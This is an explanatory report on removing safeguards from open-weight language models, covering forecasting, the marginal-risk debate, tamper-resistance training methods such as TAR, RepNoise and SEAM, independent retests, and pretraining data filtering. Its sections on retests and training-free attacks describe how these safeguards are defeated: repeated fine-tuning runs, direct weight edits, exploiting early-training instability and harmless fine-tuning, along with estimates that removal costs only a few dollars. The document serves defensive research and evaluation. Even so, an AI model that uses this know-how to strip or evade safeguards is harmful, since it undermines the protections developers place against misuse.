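Incentive analysis examines who would gain from removing a safeguard and how much money or effort removal would take. It can predict which models people will target and how their behavior will shift when those amounts change. In Commey's model, for example, attackers put more effort into finding a substitute if they value access more or find the effort less burdensome. The model gives the direction of the change but not the number of attackers or a date, and Commey recommends measuring the rates directly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) takes a related approach by profiling likely misusers before a developer publishes the weights.

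Expert elicitation means asking informed people for probabilities. It is most useful where there are no counts of past cases, such as for a new type of safeguard or for safeguards that criminals remove in private. But nobody can tell how accurate the experts are until they have made enough dated forecasts to score.

Scenario modelling shows how a conclusion changes with the assumptions. Commey compared four release policies, ranging from controlled access to open weights with few restrictions, using three sets of 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Each policy came out best under some combinations. A developer therefore can't use the model alone to choose a policy, but can use it to identify what to measure before choosing, such as how quickly each group could find a substitute.

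### Published forecasts and their record

Experts seem to have published few, if any, forecasts of safeguard removal that give both a probability and a deadline. Technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute came closest when they rated how effective and robust various defenses for open-weight models are, though they call these ratings best guesses. The ratings could help a forecaster decide whether a model belongs in the resistant 5%, but no later event could prove them right or wrong.

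Predictions about the open-closed lag are easier to check. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that in 2024 Epoch found a lag of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, and expected the gap to close rapidly. Epoch's later averages are three and four months, but at least part of the apparent drop must come from a change in method, because the three-month average covers January 2023 to October 2025, which includes the period when the earlier study found much longer lags. UK AISI's hacking results, which are more directly comparable with each other, support some narrowing.

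A simpler forecast would have done well. Someone who read the three-month estimate in October 2025 and assumed it would still hold the following May would have been off by about a month.

MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reports a warning from UK AISI that open models could soon match Mythos at hacking. "Could soon" has no deadline or probability, so the warning can't be scored. Adding "by the end of November 2026" and a probability, such as 60%, would have made it a useful test of the institute's judgment.

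### The dispute over marginal risk

The last step of the procedure, subtracting what already exists, is the most contested. Supporters of comparing a release with existing models argue that restrictions should be proportionate, and that withholding a model deprives legitimate users of it while protecting almost nobody if people can already get the same help cheaply elsewhere.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable models away from malicious people, because developers elsewhere would still publish them (Hall, *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, 2026).

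*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes a six-step method by Kapoor and colleagues for making this comparison. An assessor specifies the threat, describes the risk and the defenses that exist without open models, presents evidence of how much risk the release would add, considers how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties. Tse and colleagues observe that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

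Opponents object that the baseline keeps moving. Suppose a regulator allows any release whose danger score is no more than 5 points above that of the best model already available, which starts at 20%. Ten successive releases that each add 4 points would all pass, and together raise the score to 60%. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, but adds that better defenses could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

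Both sides can cite the same test. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. Someone who compares models would conclude that the release added very little. But the best models on the test, including open ones, were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. Someone worried that small gains add up across releases would ask how open models got that close when no single release seemed to matter.

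Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an alternative. A closed model that refuses a question, or whose provider bans the person asking, isn't a substitute for a model without safeguards that anyone can run in private. If the baseline includes all the information a closed model contains, it will subtract too much. A fairer baseline would count only the help a misuser could get from that model.

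A rule that measures open models against the best closed ones also loosens as closed models improve. Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive checks for open releases that exceed the best closed models. Since open models usually trail closed ones by several months, few would face those checks, even if all open models became far more dangerous. A fixed threshold or a baseline frozen at a stated date avoids this problem.

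However, a fixed threshold doesn't address Stoica's argument. If five developers have equally dangerous models and four publish them, the fifth adds little risk by publishing too. But each of the five could have used the same reasoning to justify publishing first. A developer can use marginal risk to estimate what its own decision changes, but a regulator that can bind all five has to consider how much risk they would add together.

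The answer may also differ between groups of users. Commey calculates how much expected access a release adds by a given date, allowing for the chance that people would have found a substitute anyway. With his baseline rates and a one-year horizon, sophisticated attackers gain 39% of the model's usefulness to them and ordinary defenders gain 50%. Opportunistic criminals, who have few alternatives, gain nearly all of it. A single figure, such as the 6 points in the worked example, doesn't show these differences, so a forecaster should repeat the subtraction for each group that matters.

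## Training a model so that its safeguards resist removal

In the worked forecast, a new open-weight model had a 5% chance of resisting attempts to remove its safeguards. Developers could raise that chance if they could train resistance into the weights. Researchers have announced several methods for this, but independent testers have since got past the best known of them.

### The aim in symbols

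The developer wants a model that keeps its ordinary abilities and stays safe after somebody alters it. Safety alone is easy to achieve. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a developer could overwrite the weights with random noise, but that would also make the model useless.

They therefore look for weights, written θ, that make a sum of two penalties as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation, the sum is:

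λ₁ · E[D(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · R(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, D is a penalty that grows with the danger of the attacked model, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. R is a penalty for any ordinary ability the unattacked model has lost. The multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

For biology, Tamirisa and colleagues set λ₁, the weight on danger after an attack, to 4 and λ₂, the weight on lost ability, to 1. If one version of a model scores 0.9 for danger and 0.2 for lost ability, its total is 4 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 3.8. If another scores 0.5 and 0.8, its total is 2.8. Training will favor the second version because its total is lower, even though it is worse at ordinary work.

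The formula averages over attacks, but a real attacker needs only one that works. A stricter aim would use the maximum instead, meaning the danger after the most effective attack within a given budget. Nobody can calculate that maximum, because it would require listing every possible attack, so developers train against a sample and hope that the protection extends to the rest.

In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) express the limit on an attacker's resources as a number of training steps. A step is one small adjustment to the model's weights after it processes a batch of examples. The developer sets a threshold of harmfulness and counts the fewest steps that push the model past it. A defense works if the attacker can't run that many. Rosati and colleagues add that a defended model must stay useful, resist training on harmful examples its developer never saw, and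 still let people fine-tune it for harmless purposes.

### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues' method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and then repeats a cycle, which they ran 750 times in their main experiments.

1. The software fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful material for 64 steps, as an attacker might.
2. It measures how dangerous the copy has become.
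3. It works out how to adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have produced a safer copy. An exact answer would take too much computing, so the method treats the change made by the attack as fixed.
4. It adds a correction that keeps the model's ordinary answers, and the internal signals behind them, close to what they were. Then it adjusts the original weights and starts again.

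The choice of danger penalty mattered a great deal. An earlier method by Peter Henderson and colleagues aimed to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this on a language model, the error rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then fell, so the attacker soon recovered. They switched to a penalty that is lower when the attacked model spreads its next-word predictions more evenly across possible words. In their simulations, this thwarted the attacker throughout the attack.

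According to Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues at first reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps in tests with 28 attacks. Their revised paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps in tests with up to 26 attacks.

The revised results still looked impressive. An undefended Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights scored 70.5% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons, where guessing would score 25%. The TAR version scored 28.1% before any attack and averaged 35.2% across 26 attacks. None of the other methods compared kept the score below 61%.

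TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the ordinary model. Tamirisa and colleagues also reported that TAR was less reliable against a common type of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources.

### Disrupting internal representations

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer turns the text into a new set of numbers, called a representation. Rosati and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training leaves the representations of harmful text intact and only steers the model away from using them. A little fine-tuning can then bring the harmful behavior back. Their method, RepNoise, is meant to destroy the information. It minimizes:

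S + α · N − β · H

S is the model's error on harmless text, so keeping it small preserves ordinary ability. N measures how far the representations of harmful text are from random noise. H is the model's error on harmful text, and the minus sign means training increases it. The multipliers α and β set the balance among the three terms.

Without N, RepNoise mostly changed the last few layers, and harmful fine-tuning quickly undid the changes. The depth of the changes seems to matter, since the defense failed completely when Rosati and colleagues stopped RepNoise from altering the earliest layers.

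Researchers tested RepNoise on a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, using software that scored the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised the undefended model's score from 0.05 to more than 0.7. The defended model's score never rose above 0.13 in the main tests.

Rosati and colleagues reported that a stronger attack could still defeat RepNoise, and so could harmful questions from a collection that the defense had not been trained on. The second weakness is serious because attackers choose their own examples.

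### Models that break when someone retrains them

In 2023, Henderson and colleagues tried to stop a language model from learning harmful tasks, using a method they called "self-destructing models". The model was of an older kind that sorts text into categories. They reasoned that once people have the weights, only a mechanism within the weights can make it harder to adapt the model for harmful uses, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

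*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes how SEAM, a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, is meant to make harmful training backfire. Each task has a direction in which a small change to the weights improves performance fastest. SEAM trains the model so that the direction for harmful tasks is as nearly opposite as possible to the direction for ordinary ones, by minimizing the cosine similarity between the two. Cosine similarity runs from 1 for identical directions to −1 for opposite ones.

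Suppose a toy model has only two weights. Its ordinary performance improves fastest in the direction (1, 0), and its harmful performance in the direction (−0.8, 0.6). The cosine similarity between these directions is −0.8, so an attacker who moves the weights 0.1 in the harmful direction also moves them 0.08 in the direction that worsens ordinary performance fastest. After enough steps, the model should stop refusing harmful requests but also lose the ability to answer them usefully.

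Wang and colleagues claimed that harmful training would inevitably damage the model's general performance. Even if that is right, the damage would not deter attackers who remove the refusals without training the model.

### What happened when others repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues published the first version of their retest in December 2024. They tested the models that the TAR and RepNoise teams had released, and attacked them only by fine-tuning, the one threat that both teams claimed their defenses could resist. They mostly varied small details of the original tests.

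The same fine-tuning attack can turn out differently each time, because fine-tuning software normally shuffles its examples. The original RepNoise tests had shuffling switched off. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different shuffles.

Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two attacks on TAR failed and a third partly succeeded, with a biology score of about 45%. In the retest, each of the three attacks produced a score above 60%, close to the undefended model's, in at least one of its five runs. RepNoise did no better, and in the stronger attacks its worst run was almost as harmful as the undefended model.

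The original results fell within the range that Qi and colleagues observed, so the developers had not misreported anything. The defense had held in their runs, but an attacker can try again. If an attack works 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

The defenses also failed more often under standard training software than under the developers' own programs, and more often under a slightly different training schedule. An early version of TAR scored about 25% on the biology test in its usual format, but more than 45% when Qi and colleagues presented the questions as a normal chat and had people or GPT-4o read the answers. A later version of TAR fixed this but became overcautious about harmless biology.

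Training on harmless data also brought the lost abilities back. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's willingness to answer harmful questions. The TAR model's biology score largely recovered after training on text the model was never meant to forget. That text did not contain the missing knowledge, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights, where both methods had hidden it.

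Qi and colleagues also examined why TAR sometimes worked. They found that the model's error jumped during the first few steps of fine-tuning, which probably damaged the model. The protection is therefore much weaker against an attacker who knows to avoid this instability. Tamirisa and colleagues had found a similar flaw in the earlier approach.

Finally, they objected to averaging results across attacks. The type of fine-tuning that most reliably broke TAR made up only 2 of the 28 original attacks. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two restore it to 70%. The average is about 28%, which looks like near-perfect protection, but an attacker who picks one of those two gets 70%.

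### Attacks that need no training

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM were designed to resist fine-tuning, but there are other ways to get past a safeguard. In May 2026, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* reported tests of two attacks that involve no training. One edits the weights directly, which counts as safeguard removal, and the other only evades the refusal.

The direct edit was by far the more effective on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. It raised the share of harmful prompts that succeeded from 13% to 85% for the undefended model, from 2% to 73% for SEAM and from 5% to 26% for TAR.

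These numbers overstate what one stripped model would do. The researchers tried 96 variants of the edit and counted a prompt as successful if it worked on any of them. Someone who uploads a stripped model would normally choose one variant. With a single variant chosen in advance, SEAM's rate was 58% and TAR's was 6%.

TAR therefore seems to resist direct editing quite well, but the study's figures conflict. In a second experiment, with the same size of Llama model and the same harmful prompts, 83% of the prompts succeeded against TAR after direct editing. That experiment also tested fine-tuning and a new defense, ART, which the researchers developed. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that succeeded after each type of attack. The last column gives the higher of the two rates, since an attacker can choose either method.

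| Defense | After fine-tuning | After direct editing | Attacker's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% | 99% |
| RepNoise | 75.8% | 87% | 87% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98% | 98% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% | 76.8% |
| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% | 67% |

RepNoise and SEAM gave almost no protection against fine-tuning, the attack they were built to resist. TAR gave some protection. The best combination reduced the share of harmful prompts that worked from 99% to 67%.

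*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined three models, including a small Llama with a self-destructive safeguard and a model whose developers had built safety into its earliest training. Attacks that involved no training substantially increased the rate of harmful responses. The study recommends that developers test models at the level of prompts, internal representations and weights before release.

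### What several hundred steps cost

In their March 2026 review, Casper and colleagues estimated that the best defenses withstand several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, counting only resistance that outside testers had checked. Developers of defenses often report much larger numbers, but some of these are counts of examples rather than steps. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps.

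Casper and colleagues remark that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They give no calculation, but a rough one is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Suppose an attacker trains a model with 8 billion weights for 500 steps, with 16,000 tokens in each step:

6 × 8 billion × (500 × 16,000) ≈ 3.8 × 10^17 operations

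A rented chip that completes 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second would need about 21 minutes for 500 steps, which would cost about $1 at $3 an hour. Five thousand steps would take about three and a half hours on that chip, or minutes on a large group of chips, and would cost about $11. Training a model with 405 billion weights would cost about 50 times as much, or roughly $54 for 500 steps.

The speed and price are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out the attacker's time, failed runs and the work of finding harmful examples. Twenty failed runs on the smaller model would add only about $20. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether finding such examples is a serious obstacle.

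In the worked forecast, an ordinary model had an even chance of losing its safeguards within two days. Safeguards that resist several hundred steps of further training would add less than an hour of computing to that time. Finding a removal method that works would add a longer delay, but only one person has to find it.

Resistance is also worth having only up to a limit. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of what the model originally cost to train, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. In practice the limit is much lower. If someone has already removed the safeguards from a similar model, an attacker can download that one instead.

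### What resistance costs ordinary users

Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points. In the version that protected refusals, the model's conversation rating fell from 8.1 to 6.3.

The May 2026 retest found a larger loss. TAR lowered the Llama model's score on the general-knowledge test from 68% to 47.4%, and SEAM lowered it to 63%. Guessing would score 25% on this test too, so TAR removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Both defenses also made the model refuse more harmless requests, though the rates stayed below 3%.

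RepNoise did much less damage to the model. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, it lowered the general-knowledge score by only one point, from 46% to 45%. But it gave almost no protection in the retest. Casper and colleagues see a similar pattern across the field, where methods that withstand repeated fine-tuning tend to damage general knowledge and fluency. A developer who competes for users has little reason to accept that damage for resistance that an attacker can overcome for a few dollars.

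Legitimate fine-tuning is a separate problem, because TAR's formula rewards the abilities a model already has but has no term for the ability to learn new ones. A hospital that wants to train the model on medical notes needs it to still be able to learn, possibly about infectious diseases.

Rosati and colleagues trained a defended and an undefended model on five harmless writing tasks, such as turning restaurant data into sentences, and the two improved equally. The training did not by itself make either model more harmful. But when the defended model was attacked after training on one of the tasks, its harmfulness score rose to 0.27, compared with 0.08 for the same attack without the harmless training.

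Qi and colleagues' result with 100 harmless examples is more worrying, because it suggests that a customer could undo the defense by accident. They argue that a safeguard that survives harmless fine-tuning would be valuable even if a determined attacker could remove it. It would at least make businesses less likely to remove safeguards by accident when they adapt a model.

### Defenses published in 2026

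ART works on the same principle as TAR, but it simulates a direct edit of the weights instead of fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, it lowered the success rate of direct editing from 93% to 49%. It also made that model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. ART is meant to be added to other defenses, since on its own it does nothing against fine-tuning.

*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counters direct editing by training the model so that its representations of harmful and harmless requests overlap, which leaves less difference between them for an edit to exploit. Other terms in the training objective keep the model refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones normally.

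In an unusually broad evaluation, the researchers compared INSEP with six other defenses under five attacks, on eight models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They trained each defense three times and repeated the attacks with three random starting points. INSEP had the best average score on a measure that combined safety and answer quality.

However, Brugere and colleagues did not test harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. An attacker could fine-tune a published model, so their good results don't show that INSEP would preserve its safeguards. The comparison also tested ART only on its own, although ART's developers propose using it alongside another defense. Both methods still need testing by researchers with no defense of their own to promote, and INSEP most needs a fine-tuning test.

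Some researchers have proposed teaching models false information about dangerous procedures, so that a model without its safeguards would answer willingly but wrongly. Casper and colleagues report that the false beliefs don't carry over reliably to new situations and can distort related facts. They suggest, among other things, training against a wider variety of attacks and starting the resistance training earlier, during pretraining. They also suspect that later training may never completely remove some knowledge. Leaving the dangerous material out of the pretraining data avoids that problem and has produced models that resist thousands of steps of further training.

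### What a fair test must contain

A fair test of a model's safeguards requires a precise claim about what they resist. Qi and colleagues compare AI defenses with burglary-resistant safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can tell exactly what the rating covers, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody can open the safe. A claim about a model could likewise include which types of change the tester tried, how skilled the tester was, and how much time and money they spent. Dollars and hours are more informative than the number of training steps, because the cost of a step depends on the size of the model.

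The tester should then attack the defense in several ways, including direct edits that need no training. At least some attacks should exploit how that defense works. The tester should also run every attack on an undefended copy of the model. If an attack fails there too, it was too weak to test the defense.

Testers need to repeat each attack many times, because five failures prove very little. An attack that succeeds 45% of the time will fail five times in a row about once in 20 tries. To rule out a success rate above 5% with the usual 95% confidence, a tester would need 59 failures in a row. Testers should report the worst result as well as the average.

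A low harmfulness score can also be misleading. Brugere and colleagues point out that scoring software counts gibberish, evasions and off-topic answers as safe. A crude attack that ruins the model can therefore make the defense look successful. Testers should measure whether the answers are coherent and direct, and should check what knowledge the model retains by posing questions in more than one format.

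The test should also cover the defense's effects on ordinary users. The tester should report how the defense affects the model's general ability, how often the model refuses harmless requests, and whether people can still fine-tune the model for legitimate work. The tester should measure the safeguards again after that fine-tuning.

Finally, someone other than the developer should be able to repeat the test. Qi and colleagues could repeat the tests of TAR and RepNoise because both development teams had published their models and code and answered questions about their methods.

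## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

TAR and RepNoise seem only to have hidden dangerous material that the models had already learned. Data filtering leaves such material out of the training data. Experiments so far show that filtering outlasts defenses added later, but most of these experiments used small models.

### Why missing knowledge is harder to restore

Someone who removes an ordinary model's refusals only has to change its behavior, because the model already contains the dangerous knowledge. If the developer left that knowledge out of the training data, the person modifying the model also has to find enough accurate text on the subject and pay to train the model on it.

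In the worked forecast, a compliance rate of 98% and an accuracy of 69% gave the model without its refusals a danger score of about 68%. Filtering the training data lowers the accuracy, while defenses that protect refusals are meant to lower the compliance rate. If filtering brought accuracy down to 25%, the level expected from guessing on a four-choice test, the score would fall to about 25% even after someone had removed the refusals.

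### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch. The team came from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They tried to keep the models from learning biology related to biological weapons, and measured the result with questions experts designed to be relevant but harmless.

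The filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of the terms stayed in the training data. This check took little compute and cleared more than 90% of documents. The second stage used a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, to classify the flagged documents, and those classified as harmless were put back.

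O'Brien and colleagues compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skipped the second stage and deleted every document the keyword search had flagged. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weak version was identical in the main phase but used both stages in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Other text replaced the deleted documents, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens. The second stage used less than 1% as much computing as training did.

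The models had 6.9 billion weights each. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

A model can score 46% on the standard multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology without knowledge of the subject, by always choosing the longest answer. To measure the filtered models' knowledge more accurately, the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a second format, in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model but higher than models with the best defenses added after training.

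The order reversed when the researchers attacked the models by fine-tuning them on weapons-related biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models resisted substantially better than the others. The filtered models may still have acquired the missing knowledge by the end, since *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes the same 10,000 steps as the most it took to recover the lost performance.

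Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the missing biology back, although it quickly undid the defenses added after training.

### What the tenfold advantage measures

O'Brien and colleagues claim that filtered models withstand more than ten times as much further training as models with defenses added after training. This does not mean that a filtered model is a tenth as dangerous, though the UK AI Security Institute's summary could give that impression by calling filtering "over 10x more effective" at resisting adversarial fine-tuning. The institute's safeguards team also ranks control of the training data as one of the two most important techniques for open-weight models, but this is not independent support because the institute's researchers helped run the experiment.

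The experiment mainly compared data filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble the internal signals that harmful text produces. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking alone and combined with training against simulated attacks on those signals. They left out TAR, which they considered computationally demanding and delicate. They also compared their attack with those in earlier studies, where existing defenses had failed within several hundred training steps.

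Two later studies measured the same kind of advantage over a different defense, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, and compared deleting whole documents with a finer method that targets individual words. The table shows how much more training an attacker needed to restore the knowledge after filtering than after unlearning.

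| Study | Largest model compared | Subject | Advantage of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Weapons-related biology | More than 10 times |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | About 7 times |
| Rathi and Radford, whole documents | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 1.5 times |
| Rathi and Radford, individual words | 1.8 billion | Medicine | 3 to 13 times |

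The figure of 1.5 is hard to reconcile with the result from O'Brien and colleagues, who also filtered whole documents. The studies differ in subject, model size and the method they compared filtering against. To judge recovery, Rathi and Radford measured how well a model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked it questions. All the results favor filtering, but a forecaster shouldn't treat "ten times" as a constant.

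### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Ten times a very small cost can still be small. With the rule of thumb used earlier for several hundred steps, the full attack on a 6.9-billion-weight model comes to:

6 × 6.9 billion × 305 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 operations

At the same assumed speed and price, that would take about 12 hours on one chip and cost about $35. Maiwald and colleagues instead used the reported running time and estimated about $50. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has what they need to run thousands more.

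O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the harder part for an attacker. The developers of the biology test spent more than $200,000 on it and its sister tests, including the accompanying collections of documents. O'Brien and colleagues infer that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble a similar collection, and that truly hazardous material could be harder to get. However, they say nobody understands how the quality of such a collection affects the attack, so a cheap, sloppy one might do nearly as well.

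Even a cost of $50,000 would deter most hobbyists, who produce nearly all the stripped models on public sites, but it would not deter a well-funded group, which might then post its model publicly. In models that process biological sequences instead of ordinary text, Maiwald and colleagues found that modest further training undid the effect of leaving data out.

### Knowledge supplied at the time of use

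A model can use a fact supplied in its prompt even if it didn't learn that fact in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question twice, once on its own and once with the abstract attached. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking to data filtering helped, and models with both defenses mostly failed to answer even when the abstract contained the answer. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models before supplying the abstracts, none of the defenses worked. The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, but this often raised their scores on the weapons-related questions.

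This weakness matters more for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because whoever runs the model decides whether to connect it to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues reply that anyone who can give a model a search tool can also search for themselves, so the model may add little. That is plausible for a single fact but less convincing for a novice who finds 20 papers and can't follow any of them. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers deliberately wrote questions that a non-expert could easily answer when given the abstract. A more useful test would measure how much a filtered model helps novices with papers they can't understand alone.

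### Where filtering has done less

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, a large model, only weakly, cutting several collections of biology-related text roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without the same cut. They trained both models to stop refusing and expected o4-mini to do better at biology, but gpt-oss scored about as well as its general ability would predict.

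Wallace and colleagues conclude that filtering produced no easy gains, and add that attackers may not make quick gains by training gpt-oss on more biology either. Halving a collection also has a very different effect from deleting it, since a fact in 40 documents will probably still appear in about 20. OpenAI separately removed some hazardous text, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that removal.

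Anthropic's published experiment found a modest effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models trained with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering out this text lowered the score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's advantage over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. General abilities did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored so close to guessing that the experiment could not have shown a large effect. Chen and colleagues left resistance to fine-tuning for future work.

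The classifier that sorted artificial documents most accurately needed too much compute to run on everything, so the researchers tried it as a second check on documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. Using both removed none of the harmful knowledge from the model, and the model's score on that knowledge rose slightly. The lighter classifier worked better alone. A developer who reports only how accurately its filter sorts test documents has therefore not shown that the filter changes what the model knows.

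Filtering seems to have little effect on behavior that requires no special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can delete, whereas a model can be abusive or compliant without having learned any particular facts. If so, filtering would do little to prevent erotic role-play, the most common commercial use of models without safeguards that Lin and colleagues found.

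Hacking is harder to classify, because the knowledge needed to attack software overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to write and repair it. None of the filtering experiments above covered hacking. The closest evidence is Moonshot's claim that removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data lowered the model's hacking score by 9.5 points. That drop is far smaller than the fall to chance in O'Brien and colleagues' biology test, though Moonshot may have removed less material. Removing more would probably mean removing explanations of how programs fail, which programmers use every day.

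Biology has a milder version of the same problem. Chen and colleagues found that overly aggressive filtering mainly hurt ordinary chemistry and biology, and Rathi and Radford's word-level filter slightly lowered biology scores when it removed medical content. The best candidates for filtering are therefore subjects that depend on specialized facts, appear in few documents and have few legitimate users.

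### Mistakes in the filter

A filter can miss dangerous documents and delete harmless ones. According to Shilov and colleagues, the biology filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was relevant. If a collection contained 10,000 dangerous documents, a filter with those rates would delete 9,800 of them, along with about 12,500 harmless ones, and miss the other 200.

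Even a small number of documents missed by a filter could matter. Shilov and colleagues trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to keep them from learning Spanish. When the filter missed even a small share of the Spanish stories, the models' Spanish improved quickly. The researchers propose confining most of what a model learns from flagged text to a reserved group of weights, then erasing those weights after training. This method worked better than filtering when some documents were missed, and reversing it took about as much further training. However, it slowed general learning by 6% in their Wikipedia experiment.

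Rathi and Radford are more optimistic. They found that a developer with a poor classifier can still filter effectively by setting it to delete far more than necessary and training a larger model on what remains. This takes more computing power and somewhat reduces the model's general ability.

### Whether the result holds for frontier models

Rathi and Radford trained models of increasing size, from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, and found that filtering affected the larger ones more. When they filtered individual words, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing, compared with about one thirtieth when they filtered whole documents. Maiwald and colleagues cite work by Roland and colleagues that found the same trend in language models of up to 5 billion weights.

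In Rathi and Radford's fine-tuning attacks, larger filtered models needed less training to catch up with unfiltered ones, as a proportion of their original training, so a larger gap in knowledge is not necessarily more durable. Unlearning's resistance to the attacks fell even faster as models grew, which increased filtering's relative advantage.

These trends were measured on models much smaller than the leading ones. The largest model in the experiments that removed a subject thoroughly had 6.9 billion weights. O'Brien and colleagues had not trained it to follow instructions, and they stopped once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the original biology test. They didn't test whether a model trained to reason at length could work out the missing facts from the biology it had learned.

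Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past a filter, or from a few it finds with a search tool. They add that such a model would have to reason at length about the subject, which would give monitoring software more chances to detect it. Such monitoring would help only with hosted models.

The evidence therefore doesn't show whether thorough filtering would work on a large model that can reason and search the web. Thorough filtering worked on small models that couldn't search, while light filtering made no visible difference to gpt-oss, a much larger model that can do both. A direct test would thoroughly filter a large reasoning model's training data, give the model a search tool and let a skilled team try to restore the missing knowledge. If Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights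 as planned, outsiders could run part of that test for hacking by measuring how much further training it takes to recover the lost 9.5 points.

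## Limits in principle, and designs that keep part of the model from the user

Data filtering makes a dangerous ability harder to restore, but someone with enough text and computing power can still restore it. Likewise, any safeguard in weights that people can freely edit can be removed with enough resources. A simple argument about the resources required explains why, but it doesn't rule out safeguards that are very hard to remove.

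### The retraining-cost argument

Suppose an attacker wants a model as capable as a published one but without its safeguards. The attacker can alter the published weights slightly, or overwrite all of them with those of a new model trained from scratch. A sensible attacker picks the cheaper option, so:

R ≤ T

R is the lowest cost of removing the safeguards, and T is the cost of training an equivalent model from scratch. Both include computing, data and skilled work.

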